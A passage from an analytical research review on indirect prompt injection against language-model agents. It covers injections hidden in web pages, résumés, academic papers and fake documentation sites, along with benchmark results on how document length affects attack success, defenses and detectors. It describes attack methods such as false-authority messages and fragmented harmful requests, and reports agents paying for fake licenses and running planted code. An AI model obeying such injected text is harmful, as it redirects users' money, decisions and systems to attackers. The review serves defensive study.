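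The later surveys don't settle the matter. Andrews's 30 sites come from headers alone, using a smaller sample and a different detection method, so they can't serve as a 2026 update of the 285 hosts. Criminal interest appears to be growing, though. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way.

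### Places where attackers can choose their reader

Job applications are an obvious way for an attacker to target recruiters' agents. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. If injections occur independently across résumés, an agent that reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of reading at least one injection. An agent that reads 100 random web pages has a 0.08% chance, based on Khodayari and colleagues' rate.

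Some academic papers also contain injected instructions. In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia found hidden text in papers by researchers at 14 institutions, including instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Someone who hides text in a paper knows roughly who will read it, what task the reader will have and what result would be useful. According to Microsoft, 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves saved in the memory of the user's assistant.

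Attackers can use search results to reach strangers who have a specific problem. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a site that posed as the documentation of a Python library. Its makers filled it with keywords about installing packages and fixing conflicts between them, which took it to the top of the search results for the library's name. Hidden text told the agent that it had to buy a $3 license key to resolve an error. A programming agent searching for help with an error would treat such a small payment as part of its job.

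This site would add only one host and perhaps a few pages to the count in a crawl of two billion pages, but it could be the first result for an agent searching for that library. The attacker had also published ten code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The repositories covered subjects including restaurant reservations, sneaker releases and visa applications, and each led to a similar site. Zscaler also found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login".

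Attackers may find it easier to post injections in reviews and comments, because the site already has readers. Khodayari and colleagues found only 220 injections in visitors' posts in the whole crawl, which suggests that few people had tried this by late 2025, or that those who had avoided the usual phrases. Even a few injections can matter to someone using a research agent, since Zhang and colleagues showed that altering one well-chosen public page can reach more than half of the runs on a topic.

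An agent's exposure therefore can't be inferred directly from a crawl. Logs of what agents read during real tasks would give a better estimate, but none of these surveys uses them.

### Whether any agent was harmed

Nearly all the documented cases show only that the injected text was present. Neither Google nor Sewani identifies an agent that obeyed it. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, but states that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

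Zscaler also sent its own agent to the two scam sites. The agent had payment tools and no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Of the 26 models tested, 4 paid for the fake license. Two models accepted the imitation DeBank site as genuine in at least one scenario, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what a sandbox test can show. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they are not evidence that an agent had paid for a license.

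Most injections found on the web are crudely worded, which also limits their effect. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models that were summarizing pages, the models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time if the page was supplied as plain text, and less often in other formats.

The clearest case of real agents acting on what they read involved llms.txt files that contained no malicious text. In August 2026, researchers reported that these files, on 120 domains, referred to software that nobody had claimed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Whoever claimed one of these references could decide what code an agent would find there. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that agents at large companies ran code the researchers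 supplied as a demonstration. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) confirms that these were working agents inside company networks.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tested the agents that visited a personal website, which carried one of three hidden instructions for 11 days. Each instruction told agents to contact a particular address and give their own name. The server logged 59 requests, of which 11 were the experimenter's own tests. The other 48 are an upper limit on how often visiting agents obeyed, since an ordinary crawler may follow any address it finds in a page. A request therefore counted as fully confirmed only if it included the agent's name.

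The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. An agent that pays $3 for a fake license may complete the rest of its task correctly, and its user may never look at the charge. Even a user who notices the charge would have to trace it to one page among the dozens or hundreds the agent read.

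## Experiments that lengthen a document around an injection

Surveys of the web can help estimate how often agents encounter injections, but they can't show whether an agent that has read more is easier to redirect. To test this, researchers can give a model a document that always contains an injection and vary the amount of harmless text around it. Exposure is then 100%, as in InjecAgent, so a change in the attack success rate (ASR) reflects a change in susceptibility.

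In most of these experiments, the model receives one document and one request and writes a single answer, rather than working as an agent. This makes length easier to control, but it leaves out anything that develops over many steps.

### The same question at two lengths

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) made an unusually clean comparison of short and long documents while testing their own defense. They started with 900 reading-comprehension questions, each with a short encyclopedic passage containing the answer. For each question, GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence with the answer and expanded the text on each side of it to between 1,500 and 2,000 words, without giving the answer away. After automatic checks, 694 questions remained, each with a short and a long version of its passage. The long versions average 4,032 words, or 4,927 tokens. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used passages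 of 100 to 300 words.

Each question appears at both lengths, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in the results. But a model wrote most of the text in the long passages, and that text may be blander than what people write.

Phan and colleagues tried five kinds of injection. The simplest is a bare instruction. Two others add formatting characters or an order to ignore earlier instructions. The fourth imitates the end of the model's answer and the start of a new message from the user. The fifth uses an invented conversation to move gradually from the passage's topic to the instruction.

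The table gives the ASR averaged over the five kinds, first for the short passages and then for the long ones.

| Defense | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the text | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning that the text may be malicious | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
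| Markers that set the text apart | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| User's question repeated after the text | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |
| MINE, a relevance filter | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Without a defense, making the text at least 13 times longer changed the average success rate by at most five points. The rate rose on Llama-3.1-70B, fell on another model and stayed the same on the third. Nearly all of the rise came from injections with formatting characters, which went from 43% to 58%, and injections with an order to ignore earlier instructions, which went from 77% to 85%. The two strongest kinds of injection already succeeded more than 96% of the time on that model's short passages, so they had almost no room to rise, and they did not fall.

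Users can get fewer correct answers even when the ASR holds steady, because a model can answer the question and follow the injection in the same reply. When Llama-3.2-3B was given short passages containing a bare instruction, it answered 45% of the questions correctly and followed the instruction 79% of the time. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the replies did both. With long passages, it still followed the instruction 79% of the time but answered only 19% of the questions correctly. Part of that drop is probably due to the difficulty of finding one sentence among 4,000 words.

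### Reminders that stopped working

The two written warnings on Llama-3.1-70B show the largest changes in the table. In short passages, the reminder cut the ASR from 70% to 43%. In long ones, the ASR with the reminder was 81%, higher than with no defense. The reversal was largest for the injection that imitates a new user message, where the ASR with the reminder rose from 23% in short passages to 89% in long ones.

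Phan and colleagues attribute this to the longer context diluting the reminder. Dilution could explain why the reminder lost its effect, but not why the model did worse with it than without it.

The collapse also occurred on only one of the three models. On the other two, the reminder had little effect even in short passages, so longer passages could not weaken it much. On Qwen3-30B, the warning about malicious text worked slightly better in long passages than in short ones. The result therefore shows that a defense that works in short text can fail in long text, but not how often this happens.

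Repeating the user's question after the text worked better in long passages than in short ones on all three models. A likely reason is that the repeated question always comes just before the model's answer, while a reminder at the top gets further from the answer as the passage grows. The user's request in an agent's context is more like the reminder at the top. In the hotel session, about 80,000 tokens separate the request from the last decision, unless the agent's software repeats the request.

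### A filter that keeps only relevant text

MINE, the defense Phan and colleagues proposed, keeps the parts of a document most relevant to the user's question instead of trying to recognize injections. It relies on the assumption that an injected instruction is usually about something else.

The software first splits the document into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long. A separate model converts the question and each span into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, scaled so that each has length 1. Call these $e_q$ for the question and $e_i$ for span $i$. Each span gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The software then adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to increase

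$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \text{sim}(e_q, e_C)^2\right) - 0.4\sum_i w_i\, d(e_i, e_C)^2$$

where $e_C$ is the weighted average of the spans, again scaled to length 1, sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings and $d$ is the distance between them. The first term grows as the average gets closer in meaning to the question. The second is a penalty for giving weight to spans that differ from the rest. At the end, the software keeps the spans with the highest weights and puts the most relevant one first.

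If a passage about an architect contains an order to write a shoe advertisement, the order scores badly on both terms and is left out. Removing the penalty raised the attack success rate on short passages with Llama-3.2-3B from 0.5% to 12%.

With MINE, the ASR for the five standard injections never exceeded 3.3%, whatever the model or length. A detector trained on known attacks reduced the ASR to zero, but it removed so much text in response to the invented conversation that Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4% of the questions correctly in short passages and 20% in long ones. With MINE, it answered 92% and 87% correctly.

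Phan and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. It surrounds the instruction with text on the document's topic, so that the filter can't separate the two, and puts one such passage at each end of the document. They tested it on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Defense | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Reminder | 61.1% | 98.3% |
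| Warning | 80.1% | 98.0% |
| Question repeated after the text | 16.3% | 39.8% |
| MINE | 4.8% | 23.2% |

MINE still has the lowest ASR of these five, but its rate is almost five times as high in long passages as in short ones. Length may not be the only cause. The filter was set to keep the top 5 spans of a short passage and the top 40 of a long one, so a disguised instruction could rank lower in a long passage and still be kept. Testing several settings at each length would show how much of the increase comes from this choice.

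The repeated question also did worse in long text against this attack, although it had done better against the standard injections. The attack was designed to get past MINE, not the repeated question, so an attack aimed at the repeated question might succeed more often.

Relevance is also a weak guide when the injection concerns the user's task. A planted guest review that tells an agent to book a particular hotel is about as relevant to a hotel search as the genuine reviews around it.

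MINE did carry over to agents in one test. With some changes for structured data, it reduced the ASR on 510 InjecAgent cases from 98.8% to 0.1% for Qwen3-30B and from 96.5% to 2.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, counting only runs with well-formed output. Repeating the request also left over a fifth of the agents' outputs malformed, a problem that doesn't show up in the reading test. The tool results in InjecAgent are short, so this test provides no evidence about length.

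### Papers, résumés, emails and code

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that could tempt a real attacker. The model reviews a research paper, decides whether a job applicant is qualified, summarizes an email thread and drafts a reply, or reviews a change to a program. The attacker wants a score of 8 or 9 out of 9, a place on the shortlist, a link in the email summary, or approval of the code. Reading-comprehension questions, by contrast, have one short answer, and an off-topic reply harms nobody. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers and Enron emails. The documents are thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long.

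Standard injections on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded every time with papers and résumés, and 20% to 25% of the time with emails. They succeeded less often on the more capable GPT-4o, where an injection that combined several standard tricks got a high score for 56% of papers, qualified 18% of applicants and put the link into 3% of email summaries. A long document is evidently not enough to make a crude injection work on a stronger model.

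GPT-4o also approved 34% of the code changes under this attack, compared with 27% when there was no injection. When the model might do what the attacker wants anyway, the difference between the two rates is more informative than the attack success rate alone.

Liu and colleagues also wrote an injection that appears to come from someone in charge, such as the conference organizers or a hiring manager, and includes reasons for the decision the attacker wants. With this message, the ASR on GPT-4o was between 69% and 89% on the four tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 had an average ASR of 61%, compared with 8% without an injection. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the average was 98% with the injection and 10% without.

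These newer models therefore remain vulnerable to a well-written injection in a long document. But the results come only from full documents, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6 would have resisted better in shorter ones. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

### The injection's position in the document

Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with the message from a false authority at three positions in the document.

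| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

In code review, an injection on the last line of the code succeeded in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for one on the first line. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that later positions are consistently more effective is somewhat too strong. Position made no difference for résumés, because the attack always succeeded. With 100 documents per position, the nine-point gap for emails could easily be chance. Success rates for the middle and the end are also almost equal in every task, so the pattern is better described as a disadvantage at the start than as a steady advantage for later text.

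The injection's position also determined the kind of text around it. The three positions were the introduction, methods and conclusion in papers, and the education section, work experience and a footnote in résumés. A model might treat a demand for a high score differently in a conclusion than in an introduction, even if both were equally far from the end. Moving whole sections with the injection inside them would separate the effect of position from that of the surrounding text.

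If the pattern also holds for agents, an injection on the page an agent has just opened might be more dangerous than one it read twenty pages earlier. Experiments on a single document can't settle this, because an agent makes a new decision after each page, when that page is the latest one it has read.

### Defenses that had looked almost perfect

Liu and colleagues argue that tests on short text make defenses look more effective than they are. They ran the same defenses on their own documents and on three earlier benchmarks with much shorter text. These were InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Open-Prompt-Injection, which uses standard language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive.

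Of the three strongest defenses, SecInfer has the model do additional computation when it answers, PromptLocate finds and deletes the injected text after a detector flags an injection, and MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

| Test | No defense | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
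| InjecAgent | 61% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues' long documents | 98% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

This is good evidence that a defense can keep attack success near zero on standard tests and still fail on realistic documents, but much weaker evidence that length is the reason. The tasks and the attackers' goals also differ, and even without a defense, attacks succeed far more often on the long documents (98%) than on AgentDojo (28%).

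The attack may also differ between rows. According to the paper's text, every row used the injection that combines standard tricks, but the last row's figures exactly match the paper's averages elsewhere for the much stronger message from a false authority. PromptLocate's ASR is also inconsistent, at 74% in the text and 45% in the table. The average of the four task results is 45%, so that figure is probably the correct one for the stronger attack.

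The task alone can make a large difference to how often an injection succeeds. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on several kinds of long document. An injection that combined standard tricks succeeded in 89% of cases when the model had to summarize a government report, but only 28% when it had to answer a question about a research paper. The research papers were slightly longer on average. A researcher who compared the government reports with a test made of short questions could easily mistake the effect of the task for an effect of length.

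The attacker's goal can matter just as much. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained with the MetaSecAlign method never obeyed the combined injection in long collections of articles from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Their injections asked for things like an advertisement, a suspicious link or a false error message. *PISanitizer* (2025) also used long HotpotQA documents and a combined injection, but its injections demanded a particular wrong answer to the user's question, and the ASR for MetaSecAlign was 56%. An injection may be harder for a model to recognize as foreign when it concerns the question the model is already answering.

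The overall pattern is the same with real documents. On real résumés, though, the message from a false authority surprisingly succeeded more often against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections (100% of cases), than against the undefended model (42%).

### One paper at three lengths

The comparison across benchmarks can't isolate the effect of length, but Liu and colleagues also ran a test that comes much closer. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and asked the model to review the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper.

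| Text supplied | No defense | Question repeated after the text | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

The undefended model obeyed nearly every time at all three lengths. The two defenses that worked on the abstract were much weaker on the full paper. The reminder on Llama-3.1-70B weakened similarly, although the models, documents and defenses differed.

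The last row of the table contains an error. Its figures are identical to the averages over all four tasks, but the paper's separate results for paper review under the same attack are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. If someone copied the wrong row into the table, the true effect of length is larger than the table shows. The direction of the result is the same whichever figures are correct.

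SecInfer shows that a short control is useful because it can prevent a failure from being wrongly blamed on length. SecInfer's ASR was at most 1% on the standard tests but already 92% on the abstract, so the attack or the task explains the failure, and length appears to have nothing to do with it. The same is true of repeating the question, which had no effect on the abstract either.

For MetaSecAlign 8B, almost all of the increase came after the two extra sections. Three lengths are too few to show whether the defense weakened steadily over the rest of the paper or suddenly at some point. The full paper also differs from the abstract in more than length, since it gives the model more reasons for a high or low score.

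PromptLocate depends on a detector called DataSentinel, which caught every injected paper in a separate test. The attacks that succeeded therefore probably did so because PromptLocate deleted the wrong text or too little of it. Finding an injection is harder in a full paper than in an abstract because there is much more text to search.

A developer who tested PromptLocate on abstracts would estimate susceptibility at 13%, when it is 45% or 56% on full papers. If the risk per session is small, the developer would underestimate it by the same factor, about 3.5 to 4.3.

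### Detectors that flag everything or nothing

A detector, unlike the model, has to decide whether a document contains an injection. It can fail by missing one or raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on their synthetic documents.

Two of the nine detectors flagged every document, with or without an injection, and two flagged none. DataSentinel flagged all of the clean papers and 54% of the clean code changes. Meta's Prompt Guard raised almost no false alarms but missed between 37% and 98% of the injections, depending on the task. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, missed at most 5% but flagged between 41% and 95% of clean documents. PIShield was arguably the best, with no false alarms, but it missed 13% of the injections in code and 85% of those in emails.

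*PISanitizer* reports similar results for documents of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel and another detector, Attention Tracker, flagged every clean document, while Prompt Guard missed 50% to 99% of the injections. Attention Tracker had flagged only 23% to 43% of clean documents in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so its false alarms depend on more than length. Neither study ran the detectors on shortened versions of the same documents, which would be necessary to measure how much length contributes to the errors.

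One remedy is to cut a long document into short segments and check each one. When Liu and colleagues tried this, shorter segments led to fewer missed injections but more false alarms. Checking more segments would by itself produce some of the extra false alarms, just as checking more pages does.

### Longer texts and other attacks

Longer text sometimes helps the defender. Geng and colleagues tested HotpotQA questions with short sets of articles and with sets about five times as long. Without a defense, the ASR of the combined injection fell from 70% with the short sets to 33% with the long ones, and that of a plain instruction from 50% to 14%. The questions in the short and long sets aren't matched, so they may account for some of the difference. But when the attacker could revise the injection after each failure, the ASR was 100% at both lengths.

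The studies' results may differ partly because a crude injection can get lost in a long text, while an attacker who revises the wording can make up for that. Repeating the user's question also seemed to work better in long passages until Phan and colleagues used their adaptive attack. A test with fixed injections could therefore make long contexts look safer than they are.

*Divide and Inject* (2026) varied the amount of filler, meaning harmless added text, in tests on agents. Its attack succeeded in 54.1% of cases with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. The rise was modest, levelled off and varied between the simulated environments. Even 16,000 tokens is only about six average web pages. The long passages that Phan and colleagues used are equivalent to two pages, compared with thirty in the hotel session.

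*LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy* (Prudnikovas, 2025), a master's thesis, tests longer documents, up to about 50,000 tokens, but measures whether models detect an injection, not whether they obey it. Models had to say whether a text contained an injection, first with the injection alone and then with increasingly long news articles around it. GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed between 87% and 99% at every length. The accuracy of the much smaller Ministral-3B fell to 14% with about 50,000 added tokens, or 4% when the instructions appeared both before and after the text. Only 3 of the 1,004 test inputs were harmless, so a model that called every input suspicious would have scored 99.7%.

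With the simpler instructions, all five models were less accurate with 5,000 added tokens than with 1,000, but the three that Prudnikovas also tested at 10,000 all improved again. Prudnikovas used a different article for each length, including one about Sherpas on Everest for 5,000 tokens and one about elections for 10,000. If length were the main cause, accuracy would be unlikely to recover when the text doubled, so the articles themselves probably made a difference. Separating their effect from that of length would require testing several articles at each length.

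## Tests of how models weigh and combine text in long inputs

Some defenses that work in short documents fail in long ones, but the experiments on documents can't show why. Researchers usually propose one of three explanations. *Dilution* means a warning or injection has less effect because it is a smaller part of the input. *Position* means text near the beginning or end has more effect than the same text in the middle. *Competition* means the outcome depends on the relative strength of the instructions in the input, and most of the other text matters little.

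These explanations lead to different predictions for the hotel session. If only dilution matters, thirty pages of reviews weaken both the user's request and the injected sentence. If position matters, the same injection could succeed on one page and fail on another. If competition matters most, an injection should work about as well among thirty pages as among three. A separate risk is that an attacker can scatter parts of an instruction through a long input and the model may put them together.

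### Dilution and the arithmetic of attention

Language models combine text through *attention*. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, a study of efficient ways to test models against injections, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

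where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of token $i$ and $s_i$ is a score for how relevant that token is to the one the model is processing. Every additional token adds a term to the denominator, so the weights of the existing tokens fall.

Suppose the user's request has 100 tokens, the injection has 30, and $e^s$ is 1,000 times as large for each of these tokens as for a token of filler. With 2,500 tokens of filler, the request gets 75% of the attention and the injection gets 23%. With 75,000 tokens of filler, they get 49% and 15%. Both shares fall by about a third, so the request still gets 3.3 times as much attention as the injection.

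In this simple case, dilution doesn't help the injection against the request. It can matter when an instruction competes with something outside the text, such as a habit from training. If the developer has told a model not to use bullet points, filler weakens the instruction but not the habit of writing them. (A real model has many layers, each with its own weights, and filler can change the scores as well as the denominator.)

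Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether models miss more harmful sentences as the amount of harmless text grows. They mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences from online comments with harmless ones, numbered the list, and asked three small models which sentences were harmful. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and 5% to 50% of the text was harmful. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

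To isolate dilution, the researchers then kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. The first decline is better evidence of dilution, since the second is partly due to the added sentences creating more chances for false alarms. The number of sentences flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful ones, so the models seem to have judged the amount of harmful text fairly well without locating all of it.

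When Llama-3 8B saw one sentence at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. Its flags could be more accurate when it read the sentences in shorter lists. The models balanced misses and false alarms best when about a quarter of the text was harmful.

Injections usually make up a much smaller share of the text than the harmful sentences in these lists, which account for at least 5%. A 30-token injection is 0.04% of the 75,000 tokens of web pages in the hotel session. The study is good evidence that small models overlook more harmful sentences as harmless text accumulates, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook injections. It also measures only detection, and a model that overlooks an injection might fail to follow it or might follow it without recognizing it as suspicious.

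### Rules that fade during a conversation

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models forget a developer's rules over a long conversation. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. Near the start, each read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, each model had to write a long report, which a program checked against the rules.

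Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any point, so the decline doesn't affect all models.

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution and tested this by adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools. Averaged over the six lengths, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose from 33% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19% to 27% for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding neutral descriptions of similar length instead produced 38% of the increase for Gemini and none of it for Llama, so the content of the added text seems to have mattered more than its length.

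This is weak evidence against the simplest version of dilution, in which any added text has the same effect. The increase for Llama is only seven percentage points, with about 180 reports in each condition, and could easily be due to chance.

Something besides the added text also seems to be involved. At turn 25, Mistral avoided bullet points in 20% of its reports both with and without the extra 10,000 tokens. The model may be copying its own earlier replies. Once it has used bullet points, that reply becomes an example for the next one, just as earlier incident numbers prompt it to include the number again. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate this effect from fading attention.

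The test included no attacks, and the formatting rules are a proxy for security rules such as never revealing a password. We don't know whether models stop following security rules at the same rate. If they do, an agent could become easier to redirect over a long session, even with an injection that is no stronger.

### Position in recent models

*Lost in the Middle*, published in 2024 by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported the best-known finding about position, which is that models of that period used the beginning and end of their input better than the middle. According to tianpan.co's *Context Length Is a Security Boundary, Not Just a Cost Line*, accuracy on questions dropped by more than 30% when the document with the answer moved from first to tenth place among twenty.

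More recent models may have largely overcome this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports little sign of the effect when the position of the relevant fragments in a long text was varied. Companies have since released stronger models. But a model that can find a fragment anywhere in a text may still give an instruction more weight in some positions than in others.

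Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that, in lists of 1,500 tokens, their small models generally detected harmful sentences best in the first third and worst in the last third. Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets. The general pattern seems to be the reverse of the LongPIBench result, where injections at the front of a document tended to succeed least often.

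The two results could have a common cause. If a model recognizes suspicious text more reliably near the beginning, it may also resist an injection there more often. This is conjecture, and testing it would require measuring detection and obedience on the same documents. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also put the request to look for harmful sentences before the list, so the first sentences were closest to that request.

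A model's performance can also depend on how far back the user's request is. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added as many as 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks for agents. On GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, they compared putting the filler before and after the task description. Performance declined more slowly when the filler came first, which left the task description close to the model's first action. An agent that reads web pages usually has the less favorable order, because the pages come after the user's request.

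So position can change what a model detects and how well it performs, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task. The blog tianpan.co argues that an attacker's new text gains an advantage over the developer's rules as those rules get further from the model's next decision. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared an old rule with a new injection at the same total length.

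### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

The same blog popularized a result from Hadeliya and colleagues, who found that longer inputs made one model refuse harmful requests more often and another less often. They placed random tokens after each of 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a test in which users ask agents to do harmful things with simulated tools, such as committing fraud or spreading disinformation.

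| Model | Refusals without filler | Refusals with the most filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | About 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Higher near its limit of 128,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Still very high at 150,000 tokens |

The two figures for Grok differ because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but the main text gives half the starting rate, which would be about 40%.

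According to the blog, severe changes in behavior occur "well before 100K tokens". Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, but the headline refusal rates are for 200,000 tokens. The study's 100,000-token mark mainly concerns how well the agents performed their tasks.

That difference matters because an agent that refuses less isn't necessarily more dangerous. Grok's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it was unlikely to complete a harmful one. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its extra refusals. Requests are also rarely followed by hundreds of pages of random tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano performed better with fiction of the same length.

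In a few cases, the agent refused only after it had started to act. These late refusals became relatively more common as inputs got longer, especially for Grok. An agent that stops halfway may already have sent an email or searched for private information, so a count of final refusals can make a session look safer than it was.

These results show that a model's refusals in short tests don't reliably predict its refusals in long ones. They provide little evidence about injections, because the harmful request came from the user. To resist an injection, an agent has to notice that an instruction came from the wrong source, even when the requested action is harmless.

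Newer models also differ in how consistently they keep refusing harmful requests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in long tasks, measures how often an agent that has refused a harmful request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The agents faced repeated pressure as the conversation grew, so the pressure, rather than the length of the text, may have led them to comply.

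### Which text influences an injected answer

*FlashRT*, by Wang and colleagues, measures competition most directly. They placed malicious text in the middle of a long context and computed an influence score for each token. The score is the average attention the token received from the attacker's desired answer in the model's middle layers. Most of their tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

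The developer's instructions, the malicious text and the user's question generally had high scores. The ordinary text before the malicious passage had little influence, and only a few scattered tokens in the ordinary text after it had noticeable influence.

If this pattern is typical, most of a long document has almost no effect on whether a model follows the user's request or an injection. That would help explain why, in tests by Phan and colleagues, longer passages barely changed how well injections worked on undefended models. It would also fit their finding that repeating the user's question after the text often made the attack less successful, although a position effect would explain that equally well.

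Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores before the malicious text to that text drawing attention away from what precedes it. They don't show scores for the same context without the malicious text, so the low scores may have another cause, such as distance from the answer. The developer's instructions scored high despite being even further from the answer, but this may be because models often give extra attention to the beginning of their input.

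The researchers also took this measurement after 300 rounds of automatic refinement, when the malicious text was already partly adapted to the model. The score measures influence on the answer the attacker wanted, so a high score for the attacker's text is unsurprising. Attention is also only an indirect measure of influence. Competition is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but this measurement can't show how an ordinary injection competes with a user's request, or whether the balance between them changes as the context grows.

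### Harmful requests that the model has to infer

Long inputs have a clearer effect when the model must combine information from several places. Fu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and inserted each one, either whole or as two to four incomplete fragments, into text from old books. They asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The table shows the average share of responses that did *not* fully carry out the harmful request.

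| Book text | Whole request | Request in fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

The fragments greatly lowered the safe share even without any book text. Adding 16,000 tokens of book text lowered it by another 12 points, but the next 48,000 lowered it by only one, so the risk did not rise steadily with length.

The averages also combine opposite trends across models. For requests in fragments, GPT-oss-120b's safe share fell from 91% without book text to 40% with 64,000 tokens of it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 8% to 22%. Even for whole requests, Gemini 3 Flash's safe share fell from 100% without book text to 55% with 64,000 tokens.

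A response counted as safe if it fell short of full compliance for any reason, including confusion, so a model could seem safer in long texts because it had failed to find the fragments of a request. Fu and colleagues checked for this with harmless requests split in the same way. GPT-oss-20b correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of these at every length, but the share of its responses to harmful requests that counted as safe fell from 89% to 48%. The model could evidently still find and combine the fragments, so lost information does not explain the decline in safety.

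More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of length. With 64,000 tokens of book text, GPT-oss-120b's safe share was 12% at the lowest reasoning setting and 63% at the highest. Without book text, the shares were 72% and 92%, so the drop caused by length shrank from 60 points to 29. A researcher who compares models at different reasoning settings could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in how well the models handle long contexts.

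The whole request placed in a book resembles an injection, since it sits in the middle of text that the user didn't write. But the models could reject it because its subject was obviously harmful. They wouldn't have that reason to reject an instruction to reserve a particular hotel.

### Instructions in separate pieces

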